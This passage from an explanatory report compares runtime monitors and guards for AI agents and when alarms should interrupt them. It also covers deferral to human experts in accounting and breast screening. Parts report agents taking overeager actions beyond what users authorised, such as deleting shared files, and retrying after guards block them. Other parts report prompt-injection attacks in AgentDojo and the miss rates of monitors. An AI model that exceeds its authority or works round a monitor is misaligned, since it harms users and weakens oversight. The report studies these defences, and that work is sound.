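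Warning the agent at 0.9 worked better than stopping it at 0.5. It led to fewer unsafe outcomes and more completed tasks, while the same share of runs ended with neither. Stopping at 0.9 led to 11 fewer unsafe outcomes per 100 tasks than warning did, but also 37 fewer completed tasks. It is the better choice only if an unsafe outcome is more than about three times as bad as an unfinished task. A fire is far worse than that, but a robot stopped at 0.9 finishes only one task in ten, and few people would keep using it. These results come from one small model in one simulator, and interrupting an agent improves the final result in some systems but not in others.

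### False alarms in simulated driving

Wang and colleagues also attached ProbGuard to Apollo, a driving system made of neural networks and hand-written rules, with no LLM. In seven simulated scenarios where the car breaks a traffic rule or crashes, they measured how long before the violation the first alarm came. They then counted alarms on safe runs from six other traffic scenes.

| Threshold | Safe runs with a false alarm | Shortest warning | Longest warning |
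|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0% | 0.01 s | 15.84 s |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.01 s | 23.02 s |
| 0.7 | 100% | 0.77 s | 38.66 s |

The warning of almost 39 seconds is of little use, because at that threshold the alarm went off on every run, safe or not. At a threshold of 0.3 there were no false alarms, but three of the seven warnings came less than a second before the unsafe state. The shortest came too late to be useful, because the monitor needs about 0.1 seconds for its calculation.

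REDriver, an earlier monitor, bases its warnings on how close the car is to breaking a rule, measured in units such as speed or distance. At its most cautious setting, it warned earlier than ProbGuard at 0.3 in three scenarios, later in two and at the same time in two. The comparison doesn't include REDriver's false-alarm rate, so it doesn't show which monitor is better.

Wang and colleagues attribute the false alarms mainly to the strictness of the higher thresholds and partly to errors in the learned chain. The training runs probably contributed too, because they came from scenarios picked to produce violations, which would make ordinary driving look more dangerous than it is. In one scenario, a difficult left turn, the chain assigns a 47% risk of collision to a slow car with no other traffic in its way. A threshold that works in one setting therefore can't be carried over to another, so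 the operator of a new system has to run it on safe cases first and count the alarms.

### Thirty runs and a short memory

ProbGuard guarantees that its estimate of the probability of staying safe is close to the true one if developers record enough runs. Wang and colleagues calculated that being within 0.1 of the true probability with 95% confidence takes between 185 and 1,016 runs for driving. For the household tasks, it takes between 530 and about 100,000 under a stronger form of the guarantee. They recorded 30 runs per scenario, so the guarantee doesn't apply to any of the results above. They present those results as a test of whether the monitor is useful with little data.

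With so few runs, the chain can easily omit a rare path to an unsafe state. A mistake the agent makes in 5% of runs has a 21% chance of not appearing in any of 30 runs (0.95³⁰). Even the full guarantee is loose for a threshold as high as 0.9. If the estimate is 0.86 and the error is up to 0.1, the true probability could be from 0.76 to 0.96.

The chain also assumes that what happens next depends only on the current state. With the three questions about the stove, a robot that left the kitchen one minute ago is in the same state as one that left nine minutes ago, so both get the same probability of staying safe. More runs won't fix this, and the guarantee doesn't cover it. The designer has to add the missing history to the state, for instance by asking whether the robot has been away for five minutes. Wang and colleagues do something similar for traffic rules with deadlines by adding a countdown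 to the state. But every extra yes-or-no question can double the number of states, which leaves fewer recorded moves for estimating each probability.

For the accounts assistant, the state would have to include whether a supplier's bank details changed during the task and whether anyone confirmed the change. Without those two facts, the €18,000 transfer to the fraudster would look like any other payment.

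*SafetyDrift* (2026) models an LLM agent's run as a Markov chain whose states record which data the agent has accessed, which capabilities it has used and whether its actions can be undone. The paper reports that the monitor detected 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps ahead, with a false-alarm rate of 11.8%. If one run in 100 led to a violation, about 7% of its alarms would be real.

### Automata learned from agent traces

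ProbGuard needs someone to write the questions and say which states are unsafe. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by building the states from the agent's logs. The method labels each step with its type, such as "search" or "edit", and uses the most recent label as the state. It adds a move between two states if one label followed the other in the logs, then drops most moves that occurred only once. The result is a finite-state machine, or automaton. The automata for 12 public collections of agent runs had between 7 and 43 states, and each took a fraction of a second to build.

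The automaton doesn't encode whether a state is dangerous, and Cho and colleagues use it to predict task failure rather than harm. Their main test used SWE-agent, which tries to fix software bugs. The monitor follows a run through the automaton and raises an alarm when the agent's cycle rate, a measure of how much it loops, passes a threshold.

The false-alarm rates in the table are calculated from Cho and colleagues' figures and the 84.3% of runs that failed.

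| Cycle-rate threshold | Failures caught | Precision | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.750 | 85.2% | 86.4% | 72% |
| 0.842 | 65.3% | 90.5% | 37% |
| 0.917 | 38.9% | 95.6% | 10% |
| 0.957 | 11.3% | 100% | 0% |

The monitor's precision of 86.4% is only 2.1 percentage points higher than the 84.3% it would get by flagging every run. At that setting, it flags almost as large a share of successful runs as of failed ones. Another version, which also uses the number of different states visited, caught 95.5% of failures at 85.9% precision. Its reported lift, the precision divided by the share of all runs that fail, was only 1.02. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that flagging every run gets a slightly higher F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) than this version, 0.914 against 0.904.

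The strictest setting is more promising for stopping runs automatically, but it misses almost nine failures in ten. It raised no false alarms, but there were only about 63 successful runs to test it on, so the true false alarm rate could be as high as 5%. Recall is low partly because SWE-agent fails in two quite different ways. In 44% of failures it gets stuck repeating its edits, which a high cycle rate can reveal. In the other 56% it stops fairly early, usually after submitting a wrong solution, and the cycle rate looks much more normal.

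The monitor did somewhat better on airline customer service, with a lift of 1.27. On retail customer service the lift was 0.95, which is worse than picking runs at random. On a second set of coding tasks the monitor caught every failure, but its precision was 16% and its lift was exactly 1, no better than random.

A trained classifier made better predictions from the same automaton, using features such as the error rate and message length in each state. On complete runs, its AUROC reached 0.94 for telecom customer service and 0.80 for SWE-agent. But a monitor has to act before the run is complete. A simpler classifier's AUROC for SWE-agent was 0.73 with the first half of each run and 0.66 with the first quarter.

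Cho and colleagues also applied ProbGuard's method to five of their collections. They had no hand-written questions for these tasks, so they used the type of the latest step as the state. ProbGuard's average AUROC was 0.64, compared with 0.82 for their own classifier. This suggests that much of ProbGuard's value comes from the expert's questions, and that a firm can't rely on the chain alone to detect danger. The comparison isn't a fair test of ProbGuard in a kitchen, where an expert can say what the danger is.

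### Checking an action just before it takes effect

A monitor can also check an action after the agent proposes it, just before it takes effect. This gives up the early warning, but the monitor doesn't have to predict what the agent will do next.

The timing of a check limits what it can prevent. *PROACT-Agent* (2026) describes a guard that runs after each new tool result and before the LLM's next step. In AgentDojo, a test in which attackers plant instructions in material that an agent reads, the guard cut the success rate of targeted attacks from 20.8% to 0.4%, excluding denial-of-service attacks. The guard can't undo a tool call that has already returned a result. If the accounts assistant has already sent the money, the guard can only prevent the next payment.

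Some checks need no prediction. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested a program that examines shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer, before an agent runs them. On 9,930 commands, it caught 95.8% of the invalid ones and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. Checking only the command's grammar and whether the named program exists caught half of the errors with no false alarms. All the false alarms came from the check on each command's options, because the help text it relies on is incomplete. An operator could therefore automatically block commands that fail either of the first two checks and treat a failure on the third as a warning. The program is not designed to detect valid commands that do harm, such as deleting the wrong folder.

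An action can also become unsafe after the agent reads the facts but before it acts. Suppose the agent reads an approved invoice and prepares to pay it, and meanwhile a colleague edits the record. The payment can still go ahead if the colleague added a note, but not if they withdrew the approval. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of telling these cases apart, using 16 kinds of database operation, such as deleting a file or granting access. One guard blocks the action if anything in the system has changed, another blocks it if the record has changed, and a third rechecks the conditions for the action (for example, that the invoice is approved and unpaid).

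| Guard | Blocked after a harmless change | Unsafe actions, all trials | Safe completions, all trials | Unlisted hazards let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45.5% | 54.5% | – |
| Any change in the system | 100% | 0% | 29.0% | 2 of 5 |
| Change to the record | 80% | 0% | 38.1% | 2 of 5 |
| Conditions checked again | 0% | 0% | 74.4% | 5 of 5 |

Zheng and colleagues chose the mix of harmful and harmless changes, so the 45.5% isn't an estimate of how often agents go wrong in practice. The comparison between guards is more informative. Rechecking the conditions blocked no harmless changes and stopped every danger on its list, but it let through all five dangers that nobody had listed, such as an expired approval. The cruder guards stopped three of those five because they react to any change. Rechecking is the better default where people know the conditions well, but blocking on any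 change to the record makes more sense for a rare action that can't be undone.

The models' stated confidence was almost no help. Its AUROC was close to 0.5, or chance, for most of the models, presumably because a model's confidence can't drop in response to a change missing from its input. When the guard relied on the model to report which version of the record it had read, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe actions, compared with none when the system tracked the version itself.

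The message an agent receives after a block affects what it tries next. In tests where no retry was safe, agents retried after 48.2% of blocks when they were told only that the record had changed and were given a possibly outdated copy of it. The rate fell to 1.6% when the message included the failed condition and its current value.

### How often these checks block harmless actions

Many dangerous actions don't break a condition that anyone can write down in advance, so some guards use an LLM to judge actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a guard for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Edits inside the user's project and actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, skip the check. For other actions, a model first decides quickly whether to allow or block, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it decides to block, it reviews the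 action again, this time reasoning before it decides.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Invented data thefts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one that goes beyond what the user authorised, such as deleting shared files after a request to tidy up. The second check makes the guard usable by cutting the false alarm rate from 8.5%, or about one in every 12 actions, to 0.4%. Even then, an agent that takes 100 actions has a 33% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors are independent, so Claude Code looks for another way after a block instead of ending the session. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 30%.

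Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later study that compared the guard with people. Each of 1,053 paid testers received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests for approval. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while the guard blocked 89%. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than real users would.

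In most of the guard's misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly took something the user had said as permission. *StepGuard* (2026), which describes another guard that checks tool calls before they run, analysed 307 harmless cases that guard had flagged. In 43.6% of them, the agent was using a sensitive tool for a legitimate purpose, and in another 25.7% it had met something suspicious but handled it safely. Many of the misses and false alarms thus depend on what the user authorised and how the agent reached that point, which the action alone doesn't show.

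Any claim about early detection also needs to include the false-alarm rate. *DreamGuard* (2026) reports a guard that intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of long unsafe runs, but a guard that stopped every agent at its first step would score 100% on that measure. Zheng and colleagues cite a study in which formal monitors caught most attacks but raised an alarm on 29.3% of harmless runs.

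The accounts firm can write its most important safety condition as a rule. Its payment system could block payments to a new account number until someone has phoned the supplier to confirm it. This would have stopped the €18,000 transfer without predicting anything. It would also delay payments to every supplier that really has changed banks, and each phone call would cost €36 on the earlier figures. It would not stop the assistant from paying a forged invoice from a supplier whose account the firm had already confirmed.

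## Deciding whether an alarm should interrupt an agent

A firm with an accurate monitor still has to decide what an alarm should do, because interruptions can ruin more runs than they rescue.

### The break-even failure rate

In February 2026, Vasudev and colleagues published a simple rule for predicting whether interruptions will help or harm. It requires results for the same tasks with and without interruptions.

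The failure rate p is the share of tasks that fail without interruptions. The recovery rate r is the share of those failing tasks that succeed with interruptions. The disruption rate d is the share of otherwise successful tasks that fail with them. Out of N tasks, interruptions add prN successes and remove (1 − p)dN, so

change in success rate = pr − (1 − p)d

The change is positive when pr > (1 − p)d, which rearranges to

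p > d ÷ (r + d)

Vasudev and colleagues tried the rule on 50 simulated household tasks from the ALFWorld benchmark, using an agent running on Qwen-3-8B, a small open model. The agent failed 89% of the tasks. The recovery rate was about 12% and the disruption rate about 56%, so the break-even failure rate is 0.56 ÷ 0.68, or 82%. The agent's failure rate is above that, so interruptions should help, by 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or about 4.5 percentage points.

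An agent with the same r and d that failed only 40% of its tasks would lose about 29 points (0.4 × 0.12 − 0.6 × 0.56), because interruptions would rescue fewer failures and ruin many more successes.

The monitor's accuracy affects the result only through r and d. Apart from chance, r is the monitor's recall multiplied by the share of flagged failures the interruption rescues, and d is its false-alarm rate multiplied by the share of wrongly flagged runs the interruption ruins. A perfect monitor would have a d of zero, but it still couldn't rescue a run the agent can't repair. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several articles, Vasudev and colleagues estimate that interrupting only the failing runs would add just 4 to 8 points.

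### A good critic that made agents worse

In the main experiment, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, called the critic, predicted during a run whether the agent would fail. Its training runs came from HotPotQA and from GAIA, which tests general assistants that use the web and other tools. On unseen tasks from these two benchmarks, its AUROC was 0.94.

When the critic's estimate of the chance of failure was above 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again (a rollback) or left the action in place and added a warning. It could intervene up to three times per task. The researchers tried each response with and without temperature scaling of the critic's scores, which gave four versions.

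| Benchmark | Model | Success without interruptions | Success with interruptions, range over four versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.5% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9–14.5% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3–31.1% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2–16.7% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% |
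| | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% |

No version outperformed the agent working alone on HotPotQA or GAIA. MiniMax-M2.1 lost about 26 points on HotPotQA even with the least harmful version. The largest gain was 2.8 points, for Qwen-3-8B on ALFWorld with unscaled warnings.

In every disruption that Vasudev and colleagues analysed, the agent would otherwise have answered correctly within its first two steps. In one run, the agent immediately identified which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. The critic flagged the answer, so the agent started a search. The critic flagged the search too, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. For MiniMax-M2.1, the share of HotPotQA tasks that ended with no answer rose from 3% to 46%.

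Waiting before the first interruption avoids some of this damage. In a separate comparison with Qwen-3-8B on HotPotQA, the success rate was 53% when rollbacks could begin only after the fifth step and 51% when the critic could act from the start. But waiting can remove the benefit of interrupting. On ALFWorld, the success rate was 4.3% with late rollbacks, compared with 5.8% without interruptions and 7.9% with unrestricted rollbacks.

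The evidence of harm is much stronger than the evidence of benefit. The experiments used 100 tasks from HotPotQA, 202 from ALFWorld and only 30 from GAIA, with two or three runs of each. Vasudev and colleagues calculate that their ALFWorld test could reliably detect only effects of about 4 points or more, so they treat the 2.8-point gain as indicating the direction of the effect, not its size. The critic's AUROC comes from many steps but only 21 tasks. The paper is a preprint, and all four authors work at Writer, a company that sells AI software to businesses.

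When r and d come from the same runs as the success rates, the formula also has to match the observed change by arithmetic, so the match isn't evidence for the rule. The formula makes a testable prediction only when r and d come from other runs. The ALFWorld pilot correctly predicted that rollbacks would help but overstated the gain, which was 4.7 points in the pilot and 2.1 on the full set.

Rates measured across a mixture of tasks can wrongly predict whether interruptions will help or hurt on one of them. Vasudev and colleagues report an r of 0.25 and a d of 0.15 for GLM-4.7 on HotPotQA and GAIA combined. GLM-4.7 fails 66% of GAIA tasks, so the rule predicts a gain of about 11 points there. All four versions instead lost between 3 and 11 points.

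### Changing the response to the same alarm

An interruption can be unnecessary even when the monitor correctly detects an error. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, studied 1,403 errors in recorded runs of agents that operate computers and websites. The agents corrected 725 of them without help, often within a few steps. One agent typed an airport code into the browser's address bar instead of the airline's form, noticed on the next step and soon returned to the airline's site.

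When an agent does need help, the kind of interruption matters. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) pairs two responses with the same monitor, which stops a coding agent's bug-fixing runs when it predicts they will fail. One response is a cold restart, which begins the task again from nothing. The other also starts a new run without memory of the old conversation, but gives the agent the stopped run's code changes to inspect, apply or ignore.

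The break-even rule works for flagged runs too, with the monitor's precision in place of p. The table applies it to Qwen3.6-27B, which fixes 66.6% of the bugs on its own. At the chosen threshold, 58.8% of the flagged runs would have failed.

| | Cold restart | Restart with old changes on offer |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged failures rescued | 20.2% | 28.9% |
| Wrongly flagged runs ruined | 27.5% | 8.8% |
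| Break-even precision | 57.7% | 23.3% |
| Change in bugs fixed | +0.2 points | +5.2 points |
| Added computation | 18% | 44% |

For a cold restart, the monitor's precision is barely above break-even, so the rescued and ruined runs nearly cancel out. Keeping the agent's earlier changes lowers the break-even precision, mainly because a wrongly stopped agent can continue from its good work. A better monitor would also have improved the cold restart, but changing the response achieved a large gain with the same monitor.

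Wang and colleagues also tested a method in which a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, advises the agent during the run. It raised the success rate of the smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 4.2 points but lowered that of Qwen3.6-27B by 3.2 points. Vasudev and colleagues likewise found that the same kind of interruption can affect models very differently, although both studies used small sets of tasks.

A retry helps only if the agent is capable of succeeding. Shi and Assunção examined coding runs from seven models and found that a score based only on how many other models failed a task predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.92. Monitors that read the run itself reached about 0.62, and they added nothing measurable once the task's difficulty and the model's general ability were known. In repeated runs by two older models, 42% of the variation in results was between runs of the same model on the same task.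 Retries can therefore fix many failures, but these monitors can't identify which ones.

If alarms mostly mark hard tasks, they are more useful for saving computation than for choosing what to retry. Wang and colleagues' monitor saved 20% of Qwen3.6-27B's computation with a stricter threshold, meant to stop about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded.

### Robot monitors and the cost of a reset

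In a simulator, researchers can return to the moment of an alarm and try each possible response from there. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) did this with AI models that control a robot arm using camera images and written instructions. The researchers saved the simulator's state every 8 or 10 steps in 1,562 runs, then ran 128,340 continuations from the saved states. The robot either carried on directly or first followed a fixed recovery script, in which it paused, sometimes let go of the object, and backed away.

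Whether the robot could still succeed depended on the response. In one of the main tests, the model OpenVLA-OFT failed 66 runs. Only 14 of these had a saved state from which carrying on had, by a cautious estimate, at least a 50% chance of success. With the recovery script also available, the number rose to 34. But when the researchers weakened the same model by adding noise to its movements, the script did worse than carrying on. Of 87 failures, 41 had such a state with the script, compared with 51 without it.

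They then calculated whether stopping and resetting the robot would be worthwhile, using a penalty of 1 for each reset and a time penalty scaled so that a typical successful run totalled 0.1. A failing run ends in a reset anyway, so stopping it early saves only the remaining time. A false alarm adds an unnecessary reset and another attempt.

One monitor raises an alarm when the robot arm stops making progress. In every 100 runs by OpenVLA-OFT, about 14 fail and the monitor catches 12 of them. Each catch saves an average of 87 steps, equivalent to 0.09 resets, for a total saving of about 1.1 resets. Each false alarm wastes about 1.24 resets, so false alarms cancel the saving unless there is fewer than one per 100 runs, a rate of 1% among the 86 successful runs. The actual rate was 7.25%, or about six false alarms, which wasted roughly 7.8 resets. In the two main tests, even a detector that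 caught every failure at the first step would waste more than it saved if its false-alarm rate exceeded 2% to 3.3%.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues compared this approach with the usual ways of judging monitors, in 15 combinations of monitor and test condition. The monitors passed 61 of 75 checks on five measures of detection and timing, including versions of AUROC. When the monitors were judged by cost, none of the 15 combinations did better than never intervening, and only 5 did better than alarms raised at random at the same rate. Beating random alarms is weak evidence of a good monitor, because a deliberately reversed version of the progress monitor also beat them in all four conditions.

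The 75 verdicts aren't independent, because the measures and test sets overlap. A monitor counted as beating a baseline only if the margin of error excluded a tie, so the zero means that no saving was established and doesn't prove that every monitor was harmful. The detection measures were also unusually easy to do well on. Every failure was a run that reached the limit of 220 steps, so counting steps separated failures from successes perfectly. When only the early part of each run was used, the progress monitor's AUROC fell from 0.979 to 0.637.

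The conclusion also depends on how often the robot fails and how it responds to an alarm. With the weakened OpenVLA-OFT, one type of monitor reduced costs in three of six tests, including one where 34% of runs failed. In the main tests, having the robot follow the recovery script instead of resetting cut the extra cost of alarms by a factor of 3 to 13, but the results still didn't establish a saving over never intervening. All the tests took place in simulation, with assumed costs and no risk that a failure would damage the robot.

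### When a failure costs more than an unfinished task

The rule of Vasudev and colleagues counts all failures equally, so paying a fraudster is no worse than leaving an invoice unpaid. A firm can correct this by measuring the cost of a harmful failure, H, in unfinished tasks. Suppose every failure without interruptions is harmful. An interruption turns a share r of these failing runs into successes and stops a further share u safely. It also leaves a share d of the good runs unfinished but harmless. Interrupting is then worthwhile when

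p × (rH + u(H − 1)) > (1 − p) × d

A rescued run avoids a loss of H, while a safely stopped run avoids H − 1 because the task is still unfinished. If H is 1, the formula reduces to the original rule.

With the earlier figures for the accounts assistant's payments, H is €18,000 ÷ €36 = 500. If the monitor holds every payment it flags, r is 0 and both u and d are 1 among flagged payments. The formula then reduces to p > 1 ÷ 500, the same 0.2% threshold as Chow's rule.

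High stakes justify more interruptions only if an interrupted run ends safely. With the ALFWorld pilot's r of 0.12 and d of 0.56, no safe stops and an H of 10, the break-even failure rate drops from 82% to 32%. But if the ruined runs end in the same harmful failures as the others, each also counts as a loss of 10, and the break-even rate returns to 82%. Suppose a monitor stops the accounts assistant just after it has saved a fraudster's bank details in a supplier's record. The next payment to that supplier will still go to the fraudster unless the monitor also restores the record.

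Whether to stop or warn the agent in the ProbGuard household tests depended on the same trade-off. In the robot tests, if each failure also caused damage that took the equivalent of one extra reset to repair, and the progress monitor's alarms came early enough to prevent that damage, the monitor's break-even false-alarm rate would rise from 1% to about 11%. Its actual rate of 7.25% would then be acceptable.

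Two runs with the same chance of failure may need different responses. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that some errors, such as opening the wrong file, are easy to reverse. The available help can also differ. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) give an agent 1 point for success, −1 for failure and 0 for quitting. They deduct 0.05 for handing the task to a stronger model and a small amount for each step.

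Suppose two runs each have an 80% chance of failure. Ignoring the penalty for steps, continuing either run is worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. If the stronger model has a 90% chance of completing the first run, handing it over is worth 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.75. If the stronger model has only a 10% chance of completing the second, handing it over is worth 0.1 − 0.9 − 0.05 = −0.85, and the agent should quit. A monitor that predicts only failure gives both runs the same score, and recalibrating it can't separate them.

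Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a controller on what happened after each possible response, instead of on failure alone. On 300 new ALFWorld tasks, it handed over 35% of runs and 45% succeeded. A controller that acted on predicted failure handed over 48%, and only 37% succeeded. However, with failures penalised so heavily, even the better controller scored only 0.03 higher on average than quitting every task at the start.

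### Running a pilot on 50 tasks

Vasudev and colleagues recommend a trial of 50 to 100 tasks before a firm lets alarms interrupt an agent. For the accounts assistant, the trial could work as follows.

1. Draw 50 tasks at random from the assistant's real work and set up a copy of the payment system that can't send money.
2. Fix the monitor's threshold, the response to an alarm, the earliest step at which it can act and the maximum number of interruptions per task.
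3. Run every task with interruptions off and again with them on, from the same starting state.
4. Count the recoveries and disruptions, and calculate p, r, d and the break-even rate.
5. Count harmful failures separately from unfinished tasks, and use the formula with H if their costs differ.
6. Switch interruptions on only if p is above the break-even rate by a clear margin.

Suppose the assistant fails 20 of the 50 tasks on its own. Interruptions rescue 4 of those and ruin 9 of the other 30. Then p is 0.4, r is 0.2 and d is 0.3. The break-even failure rate is 60%, and the assistant's is only 40%, so the firm should leave interruptions off. Turning them on would lose a net 5 tasks, or 10 percentage points.

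That result is still uncertain. If interruptions were equally likely to help or harm, 13 changed tasks would split at least as unevenly as 9 to 4 about 27% of the time. A pilot of 50 tasks will usually reveal a loss as large as 26 points (13 tasks), but it can't confirm a gain of 2.8 points (one or two tasks). Detecting small gains requires hundreds of tasks.

Some recoveries and disruptions also happen by chance, because an agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. If an agent had a 10% chance of success on every task, two sets of runs without any interruptions would show an apparent recovery rate of 10% and a disruption rate of 90%. Part of the 56% disruption rate in the ALFWorld pilot may therefore be due to chance. These chance changes cancel out on average in the overall success rate, but they make r and d misleading as measures of what interruptions do. The firm could estimate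 how many changes to expect by chance from a third set of runs, again with interruptions off.

The firm should repeat the pilot when it changes the model, the response or the kind of work. For example, Vasudev and colleagues warn that rates from question answering probably won't apply to coding.

If d is greater than r, interruptions help only when the agent fails more than half its tasks. Vasudev and colleagues suggest instead letting the agent finish the task twice and choosing the better result. On HotPotQA, a perfect choice between two runs would add 7 to 11 points, compared with 4 to 8 for perfectly targeted interruptions. Choosing is difficult in practice, though. When only one of two runs was right, their critic picked the right one in 7 of 11 cases for GLM-4.7 and 2 of 8 for Qwen-3-8B. The method also requires work that the agent can safely do twice, so the accounts assistant could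 use it to answer a tax question but not to send a payment.

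## Where stopped cases go: people, fallback systems and shut-offs

When the accounts assistant withholds an answer, the employee still needs one, and an accountant supplies it. The accountant can also be wrong, so the firm's error rate depends on both the assistant and the accountant.

### Total error after a handover

With the threshold set earlier, the assistant answers 600 of 1,000 questions and gets 40 wrong. The other 400 are the hard ones. If the firm's accountants get 20% of those wrong, then

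total errors = 40 + 0.20 × 400 = 120

The assistant alone would make 220 errors, 180 of them on the 400 hard questions. Handing the hard questions to the accountants therefore lowers the error rate as long as the accountants get fewer than 45% wrong (180 ÷ 400).

But suppose the accountants would err on only 10% of all 1,000 questions. Working alone, they would make 100 errors, 20 fewer than the combination. Since 80 of those errors fall on the hard questions, they would get 20 of the 600 easier ones wrong, half as many as the assistant. A firm that compared the combination only with the assistant would not notice that the accountants do better alone.

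The combination may still be worth having, because accountants cost money. The table uses the earlier figures of €100 for an error and €20 for an accountant's answer. Its last row assumes that the accountants' 20% error rate applies to every group of hard questions.

| Who answers | Errors | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant alone | 220 | €22,000 |
| Accountants alone | 100 | €30,000 |
| Assistant 600, accountants 400 | 120 | €20,000 |
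| Assistant 800, accountants 200 | 140 | €18,000 |

The last option is the cheapest, although Chow's rule put the best coverage at 600. That calculation treated the accountant as always right. If h(x) is the probability that the person gets case x wrong, abstaining costs c + h(x) instead of c, and the system should answer when

r(x) < c + h(x)

When c and h are both 0.2, the assistant should answer any question on which its chance of error is below 40%. Raising the cost of an error to €1,000 would change the ranking again, making the accountants alone the cheapest of the four options.

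### Training the handover on who does better

A confidence threshold makes the system hand over cases when its confidence is low, whether or not people do better on them. Learning to defer trains the system to hand over cases that people are more likely to get right than it is. Suppose the assistant is 70% sure of its answers to two questions, and accountants get 95% of questions like the first right but only 60% of questions like the second. With a threshold of 80%, the assistant would hand over both questions, while a rule trained to reduce errors would hand over only the first.

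Training such a rule requires past cases that include the system's score, a person's independent answer and the correct answer. The accounts firm doesn't have such cases for the questions the assistant answers itself, so it would have to ask the accountants to answer a sample of those questions too.

Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to medical images with a system called CoDoC, described in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023). CoDoC takes an existing diagnostic AI's confidence score, between 0 for no disease and 1 for disease, and either accepts the AI's diagnosis or sends the case to clinicians. It never processes the image itself, so a hospital can add it to a commercial product that the hospital isn't allowed to modify.

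To train CoDoC, the developers estimate how the AI's scores are distributed among past cases with and without disease, and among those that clinicians judged correctly and incorrectly. They use these distributions to calculate how much better or worse clinicians do than the AI at each possible score. A parameter λ sets the weight given to sensitivity (the share of diseased patients found) relative to specificity (the share of healthy people cleared). CoDoC defers to clinicians at the scores where they do better, which are usually in the middle of the range.

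Dvijotham and colleagues smooth the distributions, which gives a single boundary. A simpler method would try many pairs of thresholds on past cases and keep the best pair. But with few diseased patients in the data, many pairs do equally well on past cases, and there is no way to tell from the data which will do well on new ones.

The next table shows the results on mammograms from 25,856 women in England, where two readers normally examine every image and a third may settle disagreements.

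| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Two readers with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC, set to raise fewer false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |

In both settings, CoDoC sent the cases it deferred to the usual two readers. Dvijotham and colleagues report that it cut false positives by 25% and clinical workload by 66%. The specificities in the table imply a smaller cut in false positives of about 20% (from 3.9% to 3.1% of healthy women).

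On chest X-rays for tuberculosis, CoDoC cut false positives by 5% to 15% for three of five commercial AI systems. For the other two, no rule based on the confidence score could have produced a significant improvement. Deferring to clinicians doesn't help if the score doesn't indicate which cases they judge better than the AI.

These results all come from old records. *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) describes the research as purely theoretical and says that nobody tested CoDoC in a clinic. The clinicians had also read these images as part of their normal mix of work, and clinicians who receive only the difficult cases may perform differently.

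### AI triage in breast screening

Newer studies have used AI in working screening programmes. The largest randomised trial among them, MASAI in Sweden, assigned 105,934 women to either AI-supported screening or the usual reading by two radiologists. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read images scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, so a person still read every image.

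*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the final results. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, those diagnosed between screening rounds after a normal result, which was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

The trial doesn't establish the 12% cut in AusDoc's headline. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so there may have been no reduction. The trial does show that the rate was not worse by more than the 20% margin set in advance. The AI also helped the radiologists detect cancers, so we can't attribute the higher sensitivity to triage alone.

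A Spanish trial led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot let AI clear low-risk images without a human reading them. According to cancer.fr, the researchers applied both the standard and the AI-supported method in parallel to each of the 31,301 women who took part, so the standard readers could still find a cancer that AI had cleared. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that the AI-supported method found 15% more cancers but also recalled nearly 15% more women for further tests. Part of the gain may therefore come from recalling women more readily, which radiologists could also do without AI.

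*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* gives figures for Denmark's programme and for a German study of 463,094 women. Neither was a randomised trial, so differences between the women or the periods compared may explain some of the improvement.

| | Cancers found | False alarms or recalls | Radiologists' reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 29% more | False alarms 1.5% in both groups | Down 44% |
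| Spain | 15% more | Recalls up nearly 15% | Down about two-thirds |
| Denmark | 7.0 → 8.2 per 1,000 | False alarms 2.39% → 1.63% | Down 33.5% |
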